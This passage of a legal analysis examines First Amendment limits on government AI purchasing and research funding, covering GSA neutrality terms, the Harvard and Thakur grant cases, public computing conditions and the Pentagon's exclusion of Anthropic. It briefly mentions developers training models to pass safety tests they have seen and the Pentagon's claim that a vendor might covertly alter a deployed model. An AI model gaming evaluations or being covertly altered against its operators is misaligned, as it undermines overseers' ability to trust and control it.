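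Palantir also argued that GSA had no independent authority to write a rule for the whole government. That argument relies on the statutory limits that courts discussed in the vaccine cases, and it is probably weaker here because many of the terms describe the product being bought. In the spring, Baker Botts objected to GSA's initial 14-day comment period because federal law generally requires 60 days of public comment on significant purchasing policies. GSA later extended that period and took comments on the June draft for nearly seven weeks.

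Civil-liberties groups concentrated on the neutrality terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology jointly wrote to GSA about them. When the final version appeared, Tillipman's first response was "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026). She thought the changes showed how unworkable the principles were, both technically and as contract terms.

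Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the final wording left less room for "political weaponization", but that an official could still use it to push a vendor towards a political agenda. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, agreed that agencies should test models for bias, but was concerned about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said "could mean very different things to different people". She feared that an agency might use the phrase to refuse to work with a company over content the agency disliked.

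### Neutrality as a specification and as viewpoint discrimination

An agency can defend the neutrality terms by pointing to what it uses a model for. Suppose its staff ask a chatbot to summarise 4,000 public comments on a farm rule. They need to know what people wrote, so a summary that adds praise or scorn for one side doesn't meet their need. The terms set a standard for the model the agency is buying, much as the test clause does. They don't require the vendor to believe anything, and the vendor may sell a more opinionated model to other customers. If the chatbot answers the public in the agency's name, the government-speech argument also supports the agency's position.

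Critics can point out that the order condemns "woke AI" and uses DEI as its example of a dogma, an example GSA repeated in March. Two models might each add an unrequested sentence to a summary of a report on hiring, one saying that diversity programs help companies and the other that they harm them. An agency that rejected only the first model would be choosing between opinions rather than checking accuracy.

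Removing the example makes the clause's wording fairer, but officials still have to decide what counts as ideological. One official might treat the statement that humans are warming the climate as science and another as politics, so a vendor may not know which view it has to satisfy. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks secret from vendors. In June, it agreed to reveal them only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor. Secrecy makes sense for many safety tests, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, but it is harder to justify when nobody has defined what the test is supposed to measure.

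The government would probably cite *Finley*, which upheld a vague decency standard for arts grants. That case would help an agency that scores competing bids partly on objectivity. It would help less if the agency used the GSA clause to suspend a model it had already bought, because *Finley* concerned only how the government chooses grant recipients.

A vendor could show that a neutrality term favours one viewpoint and still lose, because a buyer may want a viewpoint in some of the things it buys. An agency that orders a recruitment poster, for example, can insist that the poster praise the agency. The Supreme Court's ruling for the student newspaper concerned money meant to support private people's own speech, and an agency does not buy a summarising tool for that purpose. But an agency's claim that it is only asking for neutrality becomes less convincing the more it relies on its freedom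 to choose a message.

A vendor's better argument is that the terms may reach beyond the purchase. The order addresses how developers build models, and the October clause calls for efforts to "design, train, and configure" them. Many vendors sell one model to everyone, so changing its training would also change the answers private customers get. Under the 2013 test, the agency could not defend that result as a limit on its own program. It would have to reply that the vendor can comply by adjusting only the government's copy. OMB's memorandum supports this reply because it lets agencies consider custom instructions and filters when they judge a model. The reply would fail if the agency rejected a properly adjusted copy because of the answers the vendor's consumer chatbot gives about race.

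An agency could also use the terms to hide retaliation. If a vendor's chief executive criticises the president and the vendor's model fails a secret ideology test a week later, the vendor could sue under *Umbehr*. It would want to see competitors' results on the same test. A contract right to suspend a model "at any time" would not defeat the claim, since Sindermann could challenge the loss of a job he had no right to keep.

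The October requirement to aim for accuracy would very likely survive a First Amendment challenge as a specification. The power to test for ideological content would probably survive a challenge to its wording, because an agency could use it evenly. A one-sided test would be vulnerable wherever the government could not claim the model's answers as its own speech. The March wording would have been the hardest to defend.

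An agency can reduce the risk by testing how a model handles both sides of an issue. OMB's memorandum mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might ask a model for the best case for a farm subsidy and then the best case against it, and check whether it writes both with equal care. This measures whether the model treats users alike, and no one has to decide which answer is ideological.

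### California's approach to vetting vendors

In Executive Order N-5-26, California Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to develop new certifications for AI companies that want state business. Companies would attest to and explain their policies and safeguards against harms such as illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. This vetting focuses more on how a company prevents harm than the federal terms do, since those mainly concern the accuracy and neutrality of a model's answers.

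State and federal buyers may treat the same bias testing differently. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse answers to Black applicants would help a vendor satisfy a state that asks about harmful bias, but Baker Botts warned that federal officials applying the March draft might treat such testing as ideological. A vendor can usually meet both sets of terms, since a loan chatbot that answers every applicant equally well is also more accurate. The terms would conflict if one government required a vendor to adjust answers to reflect a social goal and the other prohibited it.

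The First Amendment applies to state and federal purchasing terms in the same way. California may ask a vendor to certify that it tests the chatbot it is selling for unequal treatment. The Eighth Circuit's decision on the Israel boycott law supports certifications of that kind, though courts in California need not follow it. A vendor asked to explain its safeguards must use some judgement, but the explanation is still its own account of its product. The state would have more trouble defending the certification if it demanded explanations covering every model a company makes and published them, because the certification would then resemble the publication clause. The state could not require vendors to endorse its view of a fair society, just as the federal government could not require them to denounce DEI.

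### Voluntary access to unreleased models

Vendors must accept the neutrality terms to sell to the government. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, instead relies on developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models before release. An industry accord followed in September. In August, White House officials said the government would review closed models for security risks but not open ones, according to a *New York Times* report that Will cites.

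Joining a voluntary arrangement does not appear to affect a vendor's eligibility for federal contracts. Vought's December 2025 memorandum, which came before both the order and the accord, does not include access to unreleased models among the things language-model vendors must supply. The reported terms of GSA's October clause concern the product and the government's data, and none depends on whether a vendor has joined such an arrangement.

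An agency could still decide to favour companies that take part. It would normally have to announce this in its invitation to bid, because federal agencies must judge offers on the factors they have published. A rival bidder could protest against a preference that was unannounced or had nothing to do with the purchase. Early access to a model might help an agency that plans to use that model on a sensitive network, but access to an unrelated model probably would not improve a farm-loan chatbot.

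An announced preference for companies that give early access would raise only a modest First Amendment problem. Letting government testers use a model is closer to conduct than speech, like letting military recruiters onto a campus. If membership also required companies to publish a shared statement about the dangers of AI, a preference for members would pressure vendors to express an opinion, and a strict requirement to join would come close to the pledge clause.

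### When pressure to volunteer becomes coercion

Officials can also apply pressure without writing anything into a contract. The leading case on this is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates banks and insurance companies. Her department was investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members, and some of the policies broke state law. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to gun groups.

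The NRA's complaint alleged that she went further when she met privately with executives from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. She allegedly told them that they had broken other insurance rules and offered to overlook those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's later cut its ties with the NRA.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these facts, if true, violated the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use the government's power to punish or suppress speech they dislike, either directly or through a private company. Vullo could enforce insurance law, but the NRA's violations did not entitle her to use that law against its advocacy.

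Sotomayor looked at the whole exchange to decide whether it amounted to a threat. Like the lower courts, she considered the official's word choice and tone, whether the official had power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. She treated no single factor as decisive, but gave heavy weight to Vullo's power over Lloyd's and the alleged offer of leniency. In 2025, however, the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claims because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

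Suppose an AI developer declines to give the government early access. A White House official who calls the decision reckless and urges the company to reconsider, or even describes the refusal in a speech, is trying to persuade it. It would be different if the official in charge of the company's $50 million contract phoned to say that renewal would be "much easier" if the company provided access. That official has power over the company and has hinted at a consequence, so the call could still be unconstitutional coercion despite its polite wording.

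Even then, *Vullo* would help the developer only if the pressure was aimed at speech. A threat meant to get testers access to a model before release might break purchasing law without violating the First Amendment. The developer would have a much stronger free speech claim if officials used early access to demand changes to the model's political answers, or threatened the developer's contract because it had publicly criticised the accord.

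The closest parallel to *Vullo* would be an official telling a cloud provider that its federal business would suffer unless it stopped renting computers to a laboratory that had criticised the government's AI policy. The laboratory would be in the NRA's position and could sue even if it had never sought a federal contract.

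## 2025 to 2026: Conditions on research grants and public computing

The official in the NRA's case allegedly pressured insurers to harm a group she disliked. In 2025, federal officials acted against universities and researchers directly, often by cancelling grants already awarded. The lawsuits that followed show how judges now treat the demands an agency makes of a laboratory it funds, though they are not about AI safety.

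### Ten demands to Harvard

On April 11, 2025, federal officials sent Harvard University a letter listing ten terms it had to accept to keep its funding. The terms required Harvard to audit its students, faculty and leaders for "viewpoint diversity", recruit a "critical mass" of people who would add to it, and close its DEI programs. Only one term concerned antisemitism, which the government later gave as its reason for acting. Harvard refused on April 14. Within hours, the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. Agencies later sent Harvard notices ending more than 950 research projects.

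Judge Allison Burroughs of the U.S. District Court ruled for Harvard that September in *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025). She found that the government had retaliated against the university for refusing the terms and for suing. Before the freeze, officials had not weighed the value of any grant or gathered data on antisemitism at Harvard. After the Pentagon's research agency supposedly ended one grant, agency staff kept working with the Harvard team and paid a bill of about $373,000.

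Burroughs also held that the terms were unconstitutional conditions, citing *Perry* and the 2013 decision on the prostitution pledge. She did not use *Rust* in that analysis, and it would have fit poorly, because a rule about whom a history department hires does not define the limits of a grant for medical research. She doubted that the conditions claim was separate from the retaliation claim, and both rested on the same letters.

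The government wanted Burroughs to treat Harvard as a contractor and apply *Pickering* balancing. She declined because the government cited no binding authority that a private university becomes a contractor by accepting research grants, and because academic freedom was at stake. She added that Harvard would have won under that test too. Other judges may disagree, but her reasoning would help a university AI laboratory resist the argument that a grant makes it part of the government's workforce.

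Burroughs's *Judgment* (October 2025) permanently bars the government from enforcing the terms or withholding further money in retaliation for protected speech. It restored more than $2.6 billion in research funding, according to Casey and Thanawala's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026).

The government appealed to the First Circuit, which heard argument on October 5, 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism. He argued instead that Harvard had sued in the wrong court and that there is "no First Amendment right to money". The three judges appeared sceptical and had apparently not ruled by early December.

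### Research grants cancelled for their viewpoint

Harvard could prove its case largely from the government's own letters, but many other researchers who lost grants in 2025 received only a form letter. That April, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) used such letters to end research grants at the University of California, citing changed priorities. Executive orders had required agencies to end grants connected with DEI. One of the researchers who sued, the physician Neeta Thakur, was studying how to reduce harm from wildfire smoke in poor communities and communities of colour.

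In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) upheld a preliminary order restoring grants that agencies had ended under the DEI orders. The court found that the agencies had singled out grants from many programs solely because of the views the recipients seemed to express, which probably violated the First Amendment. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026) puts the value of the grants at about $324 million.

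The government has asked the Supreme Court to reverse. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues argue that *Rust* and *Finley* let the government favour some viewpoints when it chooses which projects to fund. They point out that new presidents routinely change funding priorities, and that President Biden had favoured grants that advanced equity. The programs are also highly selective, with the NEH funding about 900 of the 5,700 applications it receives each year.

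The Ninth Circuit had relied on Justice O'Connor's warning in *Finley* about using subsidies to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. According to Sauer and colleagues, that warning covers only conditions that reach outside the funded program, as in the 2013 case. This reading is strained because O'Connor was discussing how an agency picks artists for grants, a choice made inside the program. *Rust* supports the government more, but the clinic rules in that case set the limits of one program in advance, while the agencies in *Thakur* searched existing grants in many programs for views they disliked.

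The government has a stronger argument when it selects research by topic than when it selects by opinion. An agency may stop funding research on AI and employment and move the money to research on AI and weapons. If it keeps funding research on AI and employment but cancels only the projects that expect job losses, it is penalising a viewpoint. A government victory in *Thakur* could allow those cancellations too.

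### Which court can restore a grant

The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington that mainly awards money. Federal district courts, the ordinary trial courts, can order an agency to stop breaking the law. Judges decide where a claim belongs by asking whether it is "at its essence" about a contract, which depends on the source of the right the plaintiff claims and the kind of relief sought.

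Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 moved many grant cases towards the contract court. In *Department of Education v. California* (April), the justices let the government stop paying certain teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued. They reasoned that a district judge probably lacked the power to order the payments. *NIH v. American Public Health Association* (August) involved about $800 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

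Eight justices split evenly over whether the whole NIH case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims or in the district court, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote decided the outcome. She thought a district court could review the guidance that set the agency's funding priorities, but that challenges to the terminations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Both orders were emergency rulings, and Burroughs said that they had not been "models of clarity".

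In *Thakur*, the First Amendment claim of researchers who lost grants under the DEI orders stayed in the district court. A second group argued that agencies had acted arbitrarily by ending grants without explaining why. The Ninth Circuit held that the district court probably could not hear that claim, and lifted the order protecting those grants. As a result, an agency that ends a grant without giving a real reason may face only a claim for money, even though it might have had to restore the grant if it had admitted to punishing a viewpoint.

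Even the grant money may be hard to recover. As Burroughs noted, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear First Amendment claims, because the amendment does not itself require the government to pay anyone. The court also lacks a general power to order an agency to behave differently in future. A research grant is usually an agreement between an agency and a university, so a researcher may have no contract to sue on. Federal regulations also let agencies include a term allowing them to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", which makes a breach harder to prove.

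The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs Response Brief* (2026) argues that the Tucker Act does not govern the Harvard faculty's suit because they are not parties to the university's contracts. Judge Morgan Christen rejected a similar argument in her concurrence in *Thakur*, writing that a claim for grant money is contractual whoever brings it. If she is right and the Court of Federal Claims also turns researchers away, no court could hear a researcher's own complaint that a termination was arbitrary.

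A researcher with evidence of viewpoint discrimination should therefore sue in district court under the First Amendment. Speed matters as much as the amount recovered, because damages awarded two years later cannot bring back staff who have left or an experiment that has lapsed. An early order can keep the research team employed. Challenging an unlawful condition when the agency announces it, before any termination, may also be safer.

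### A penalty on arts applications

In February 2025, the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), the agency in *Finley*, began requiring grant applicants to confirm they understood that federal money must not "promote gender ideology", a phrase from an executive order on sex and gender. The agency withdrew the requirement after several arts groups sued. It then announced that its chairperson would consider at the final stage whether a project promoted gender ideology, which could only count against an application.

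Judge William Smith blocked the new policy that September in *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts* (2025). Using the test from the Boston flag case, he held that funded art is the artists' own speech, so the agency could not penalise a viewpoint in it. The government argued that the relevant speech was its own decision to fund a work. Smith rejected this argument, which would turn almost every grant into government speech.

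The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 7, 2026. *Judges press NEA on 'gender ideology' grant penalty* (Schrader, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Jennifer Utrecht, conceded that the factor was viewpoint-based and always worked as a penalty. She argued that the agency acts as a patron and turns down most applicants, which was O'Connor's reasoning in *Finley*. One judge compared the policy to taking five points off every Black applicant's score, which would be unlawful even if some of them still won. Another asked whether a president could penalise applications from members of ten groups that consistently voted against him. Utrecht said that was not the government's position.

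The concession makes this an easier case than *Finley*, where the law required the agency to consider decency but did not specify how much weight to give it or which applicants it should count against. A science agency would face the arts groups' argument if it marked down every proposal that "promotes AI doom" but none that dismisses the danger.

### Certifications about diversity programs

Another 2025 order directed agencies to make grant recipients certify that they do not run DEI programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. Recipients also had to agree that compliance was "material" to payment, which exposes them to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The certification does not require anyone to profess a belief, but it covers everything a recipient does, and it was unclear which diversity programs the government considered illegal.

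Judges have disagreed about whether this violates the First Amendment. A trial judge in Chicago blocked the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against Chicago Women in Trades, a group that trains women for construction jobs. He relied on the 2013 decision because the certification covered programs that the government did not fund. That ruling is on appeal to the Seventh Circuit. In 2026, the Fourth Circuit ruled for the government and vacated an order that diversity officers and professors had won in Maryland. It reasoned that the certification, as written, requires recipients only to obey existing law, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to break that law.

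The Fourth Circuit's reading follows from *FAIR*, since the government may directly require people to obey anti-discrimination law. The reading still allows a later challenge if officials use the certification against a lawful program. But a university that fears officials will do so might close the program anyway, and a later suit would not help the students who had used it.

The Ninth Circuit avoided the speech question in *County of King v. Turner* (2026). King County, Washington, and dozens of other local governments had sued over terms in federal housing and transport grants, including the DEI certification and bans on using the money to promote "gender ideology", "elective abortions" or "illegal immigration". The court began with whether Congress had authorised the agencies to add these terms, and in August 2026 a divided panel left most of the order blocking them in place. Judge Margaret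 McKeown wrote that the government could not defend the terms as "merely ensuring compliance with existing law", according to the Mountain View Voice.

PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision* (2026) explains that agencies may still require compliance with Title VI, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programs, but may not extend DEI conditions to a recipient's unfunded programs. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in the 2013 prostitution-pledge case, although the Ninth Circuit relied on the agencies' statutory powers rather than on that case or *Rust*. A university could use the same argument if a computing program required safety practices in every department without authority from Congress.

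### Money withheld from states over AI laws

The City of San Francisco's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties* notes that the local governments also relied on limits on federal spending power. Those limits would be the main issue in a dispute over federal pressure on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to make states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. He also told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

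A state that lost money would probably argue that Congress never authorised the condition; it would not bring a free speech claim like Harvard's. It could also rely on *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Under *Dole*, a condition must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not so harsh that it compels the state to accept. In 2012, the Court found compulsion when Congress threatened states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which typically made up more than a tenth of a state's budget. Broadband money is a much smaller share, so a state would do better to argue that a chatbot law is unrelated to laying cable.

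In the order, the president told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. But this only helps determine which states might lose money. A developer that objects to a state's disclosure law can sue the state, as xAI did. It does not gain a free speech claim when the federal government presses a state to repeal a law or fails to do so.

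### What public computing programs require

The main federal program for lending computing power to AI researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and companies that contributed computers, cloud credits and models. Its first call for proposals favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including work on testing models and understanding how they reach their answers. *Rust* and *Finley* both allow the government to choose topics in this way.

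NAIRR's security terms vary because researchers use machines owned by different laboratories and companies and must follow each operator's rules. The main track is for open research, and a separate track serves projects with sensitive data, such as medical records. The pilot does not appear to have a general rule requiring researchers to pass a safety test before releasing a model or to get an official's approval before publishing. This fits a federal policy dating from 1985 that the results of basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification when national security requires secrecy.

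CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, does not yet have terms for its users. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, set up a consortium to design the cluster, which is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium must send the legislature a plan by January 1, 2027, with recommendations on which projects to support. A preference for safety research would be easy to defend. "Equitable" gives officials more room to judge an applicant's views, so the plan should define it by something they can check, such as whether small colleges get access.

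President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 had the most explicit safety terms of the three, though it offered land rather than computing time. It told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build and pay for large AI data centres. Companies would have had to evaluate the national security implications of models developed on the sites and meet standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security that also covered model weights. The order did not make publishing those evaluations a general condition of a lease. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, apparently before any company had signed a lease on those terms.

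A First Amendment challenge to the lease terms would probably have failed, because the terms mostly required testing and security, and the evaluations concerned work done on the government's own land. A term covering models the company developed elsewhere would have needed the same justification as the whole-company clause.

### A university laboratory on public computers

Suppose a university laboratory gets 200,000 hours of computing time from a public program to study how people trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. It will train a small model of its own and publish its findings. The program imposes three terms:

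- The laboratory must encrypt the model's weights, limit who can log in, and report break-ins.
- Before releasing the model, it must run the program's tests for help with chemical weapons and send in the results.
- It must wait 30 days after giving the program a draft paper before publishing.

Computing time is most like a subsidy, because the government gives the laboratory something of value for research that the laboratory has chosen and will publish under its own name. The government is not buying anything, so it cannot rely on a customer's need to specify a product. That would change if the program commissioned the model for an agency's use.

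The program could also be compared to a forum, which is a place or fund that the government opens to private speakers. The comparison is imperfect because a computer cluster is not a place where speakers meet an audience, and reviewers usually choose among competing proposals. In the library filter case, four justices refused to treat internet terminals as a forum. The comparison is stronger if the program gives computing time to every qualified applicant, much as the University of Virginia's student fund supported eligible groups. Whether or not the program counts as a forum, officials may not punish researchers for their opinions if it supports private speech.

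The security term is valid because it regulates conduct, protects the program's machines and other users' data, and applies only to work the program supports. Its validity would be doubtful if it required the laboratory to keep the weights secret after the project ended, because the argument that weights are speech is stronger when they are shared with colleagues for study than when they are part of a product. The program can protect the weights while they are on its machines and let the laboratory decide whether to release them later.

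The pre-release testing term is also valid as written, because the laboratory only has to run the tests and report the results to its funder, and may release the model whatever the results. If the model had to pass the tests first, the term could block the release of weights that other researchers want to study, and a court might treat it as a prior restraint. A court might still uphold a narrow pass mark for nerve-agent instructions, but it would probably strike down one for political neutrality, because the model is not an agency's tool and its output is not government speech.

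The publication delay is the hardest condition to judge, but this version is probably valid. It ends automatically, covers only the funded project, and applies whether a paper praises or criticises the government. It also gives companies time to fix a flaw before others learn to exploit it, and security researchers often accept such delays voluntarily. Judge Greene struck down Stanford's clause mainly because it let an official block publication on vague grounds, which this condition does not allow. The program should still permit faster publication when a delay would do real harm, for example when a legislature is about to vote on the systems the laboratory studied.

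The term would probably be unconstitutional if the wait lasted until an official was satisfied instead of ending after 30 days, since it would then work like the review clause. It would also be unconstitutional if it covered papers based on work done on other computers, or if it delayed only papers critical of the government.

If the program cut off the laboratory's access because a paper embarrassed an agency, the laboratory could bring a First Amendment claim. It should sue a federal program in district court. The government might reply that the laboratory is asking a judge to enforce a contract, but that argument is weaker than it was against Harvard because the laboratory wants computing time, not money. The Tucker Act does not apply to a state program such as CalCompute, so the laboratory could ask a federal district court to order state officials to restore its access.

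## 2026: The Pentagon, Anthropic and a contract term about safety limits

In 2026, two federal courts considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic, an AI vendor, and reached different results. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for two purposes.

### Two limits on military use

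American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic lifted many of its usual restrictions for military customers, who could use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

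These two limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. At first the Pentagon did not seem to mind them. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to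 another vendor.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### An ultimatum and what followed

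Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

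Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not accept the demand "in good conscience". The government then took three steps:

- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. His post called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
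- On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. This shut it out of military systems both as a contractor and as a subcontractor.

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's post, but the contract talks continued. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on March 9.

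### When the government wants fewer safety limits

An agency that uses the test clause is asking for more safety, whereas the Pentagon wanted a vendor to remove a safety limit. The First Amendment protects speech, so it applies the same way whether a contract term adds safety limits or removes them. A judge would ask whether the term makes the vendor say anything, whether it applies beyond the purchase, and whether officials are punishing the vendor for its opinions. If an agency may contract for a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making, it may also contract for one without that limit.

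The "any lawful use" term would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. It concerned what the Pentagon could do with a product it was paying for, and it didn't require Anthropic to say that autonomous weapons are safe. It resembled the licence in GSA's March draft, which would also have been hard to challenge on that ground.

Neither court held that the Pentagon was barred from asking for the term. Anthropic's main free speech claim was that the government had retaliated against it for what it said about the term, so both courts had to decide why the government acted. Anthropic did not make the *303 Creative* argument that the government was trying to dictate the values in an expressive work.

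### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. As in *Umbehr*, the government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

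The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed. She cited *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognised that contract talks with public-sector unions can raise questions of great public concern. She also cited *Vullo*, in which the Court had rejected a similar argument about business relationships. In her view, Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Pentagon, privately and publicly, what its limits were and why.

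The government did not dispute that its response would deter speech. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about what might happen to them if they kept working with it.

Lin relied on officials' own writing as evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In a four-page memorandum on March 2, the Pentagon's only written analysis of the risk, Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat, partly by acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

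The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The Pentagon had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if that were so, Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the term. The government could answer that the refusal revealed Anthropic's willingness to put its own judgement first.

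Lin also examined Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

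### Why *Pickering* balancing did not apply

Lin held that *Pickering* balancing, which gives the government extra leeway as an employer or buyer, covers decisions such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. The government had gone much further by permanently barring Anthropic from all federal work, telling military contractors to cut every tie with it, and making a public example of it to deter other companies. She considered this an exercise of the government's sovereign power rather than a purchasing decision.

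The government's lawyer had largely accepted the distinction at a hearing on July 30, agreeing that the test does not cover actions beyond maintaining or ending a contract. The legal journalist Roger Parloff covered the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

Lin would have reached the same result under *Pickering*. She thought Anthropic was addressing a matter of public concern because it was discussing how far the government should use frontier AI, not just the wording of one contract. The government's interest in secure military systems did not justify a ban at agencies with no military role or on private business unrelated to defence. Officials had also not behaved as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

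At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Under *Umbehr*, the answer should be no, because stopping criticism is not one of the government's interests as a buyer.

Lin's ruling lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons and does not order the Pentagon to use Claude. She called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Joel Thayer, who had supported the government in the Washington case, still thought she had gone too far. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another vendor, but a weaker reason to stop a civilian agency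 from using Claude.

### A broader statute in Washington

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Lin was reviewing, from the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days after receiving notice to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision.

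Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin read this to mean covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had failed to follow the law's procedures, partly because nothing showed that he had seriously considered less intrusive measures.

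The government had more success under the 2018 law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under that law while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchasing during a war. As a result, contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. In June, the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its challenge (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

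On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas began with the statute, which he read to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under that reading, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

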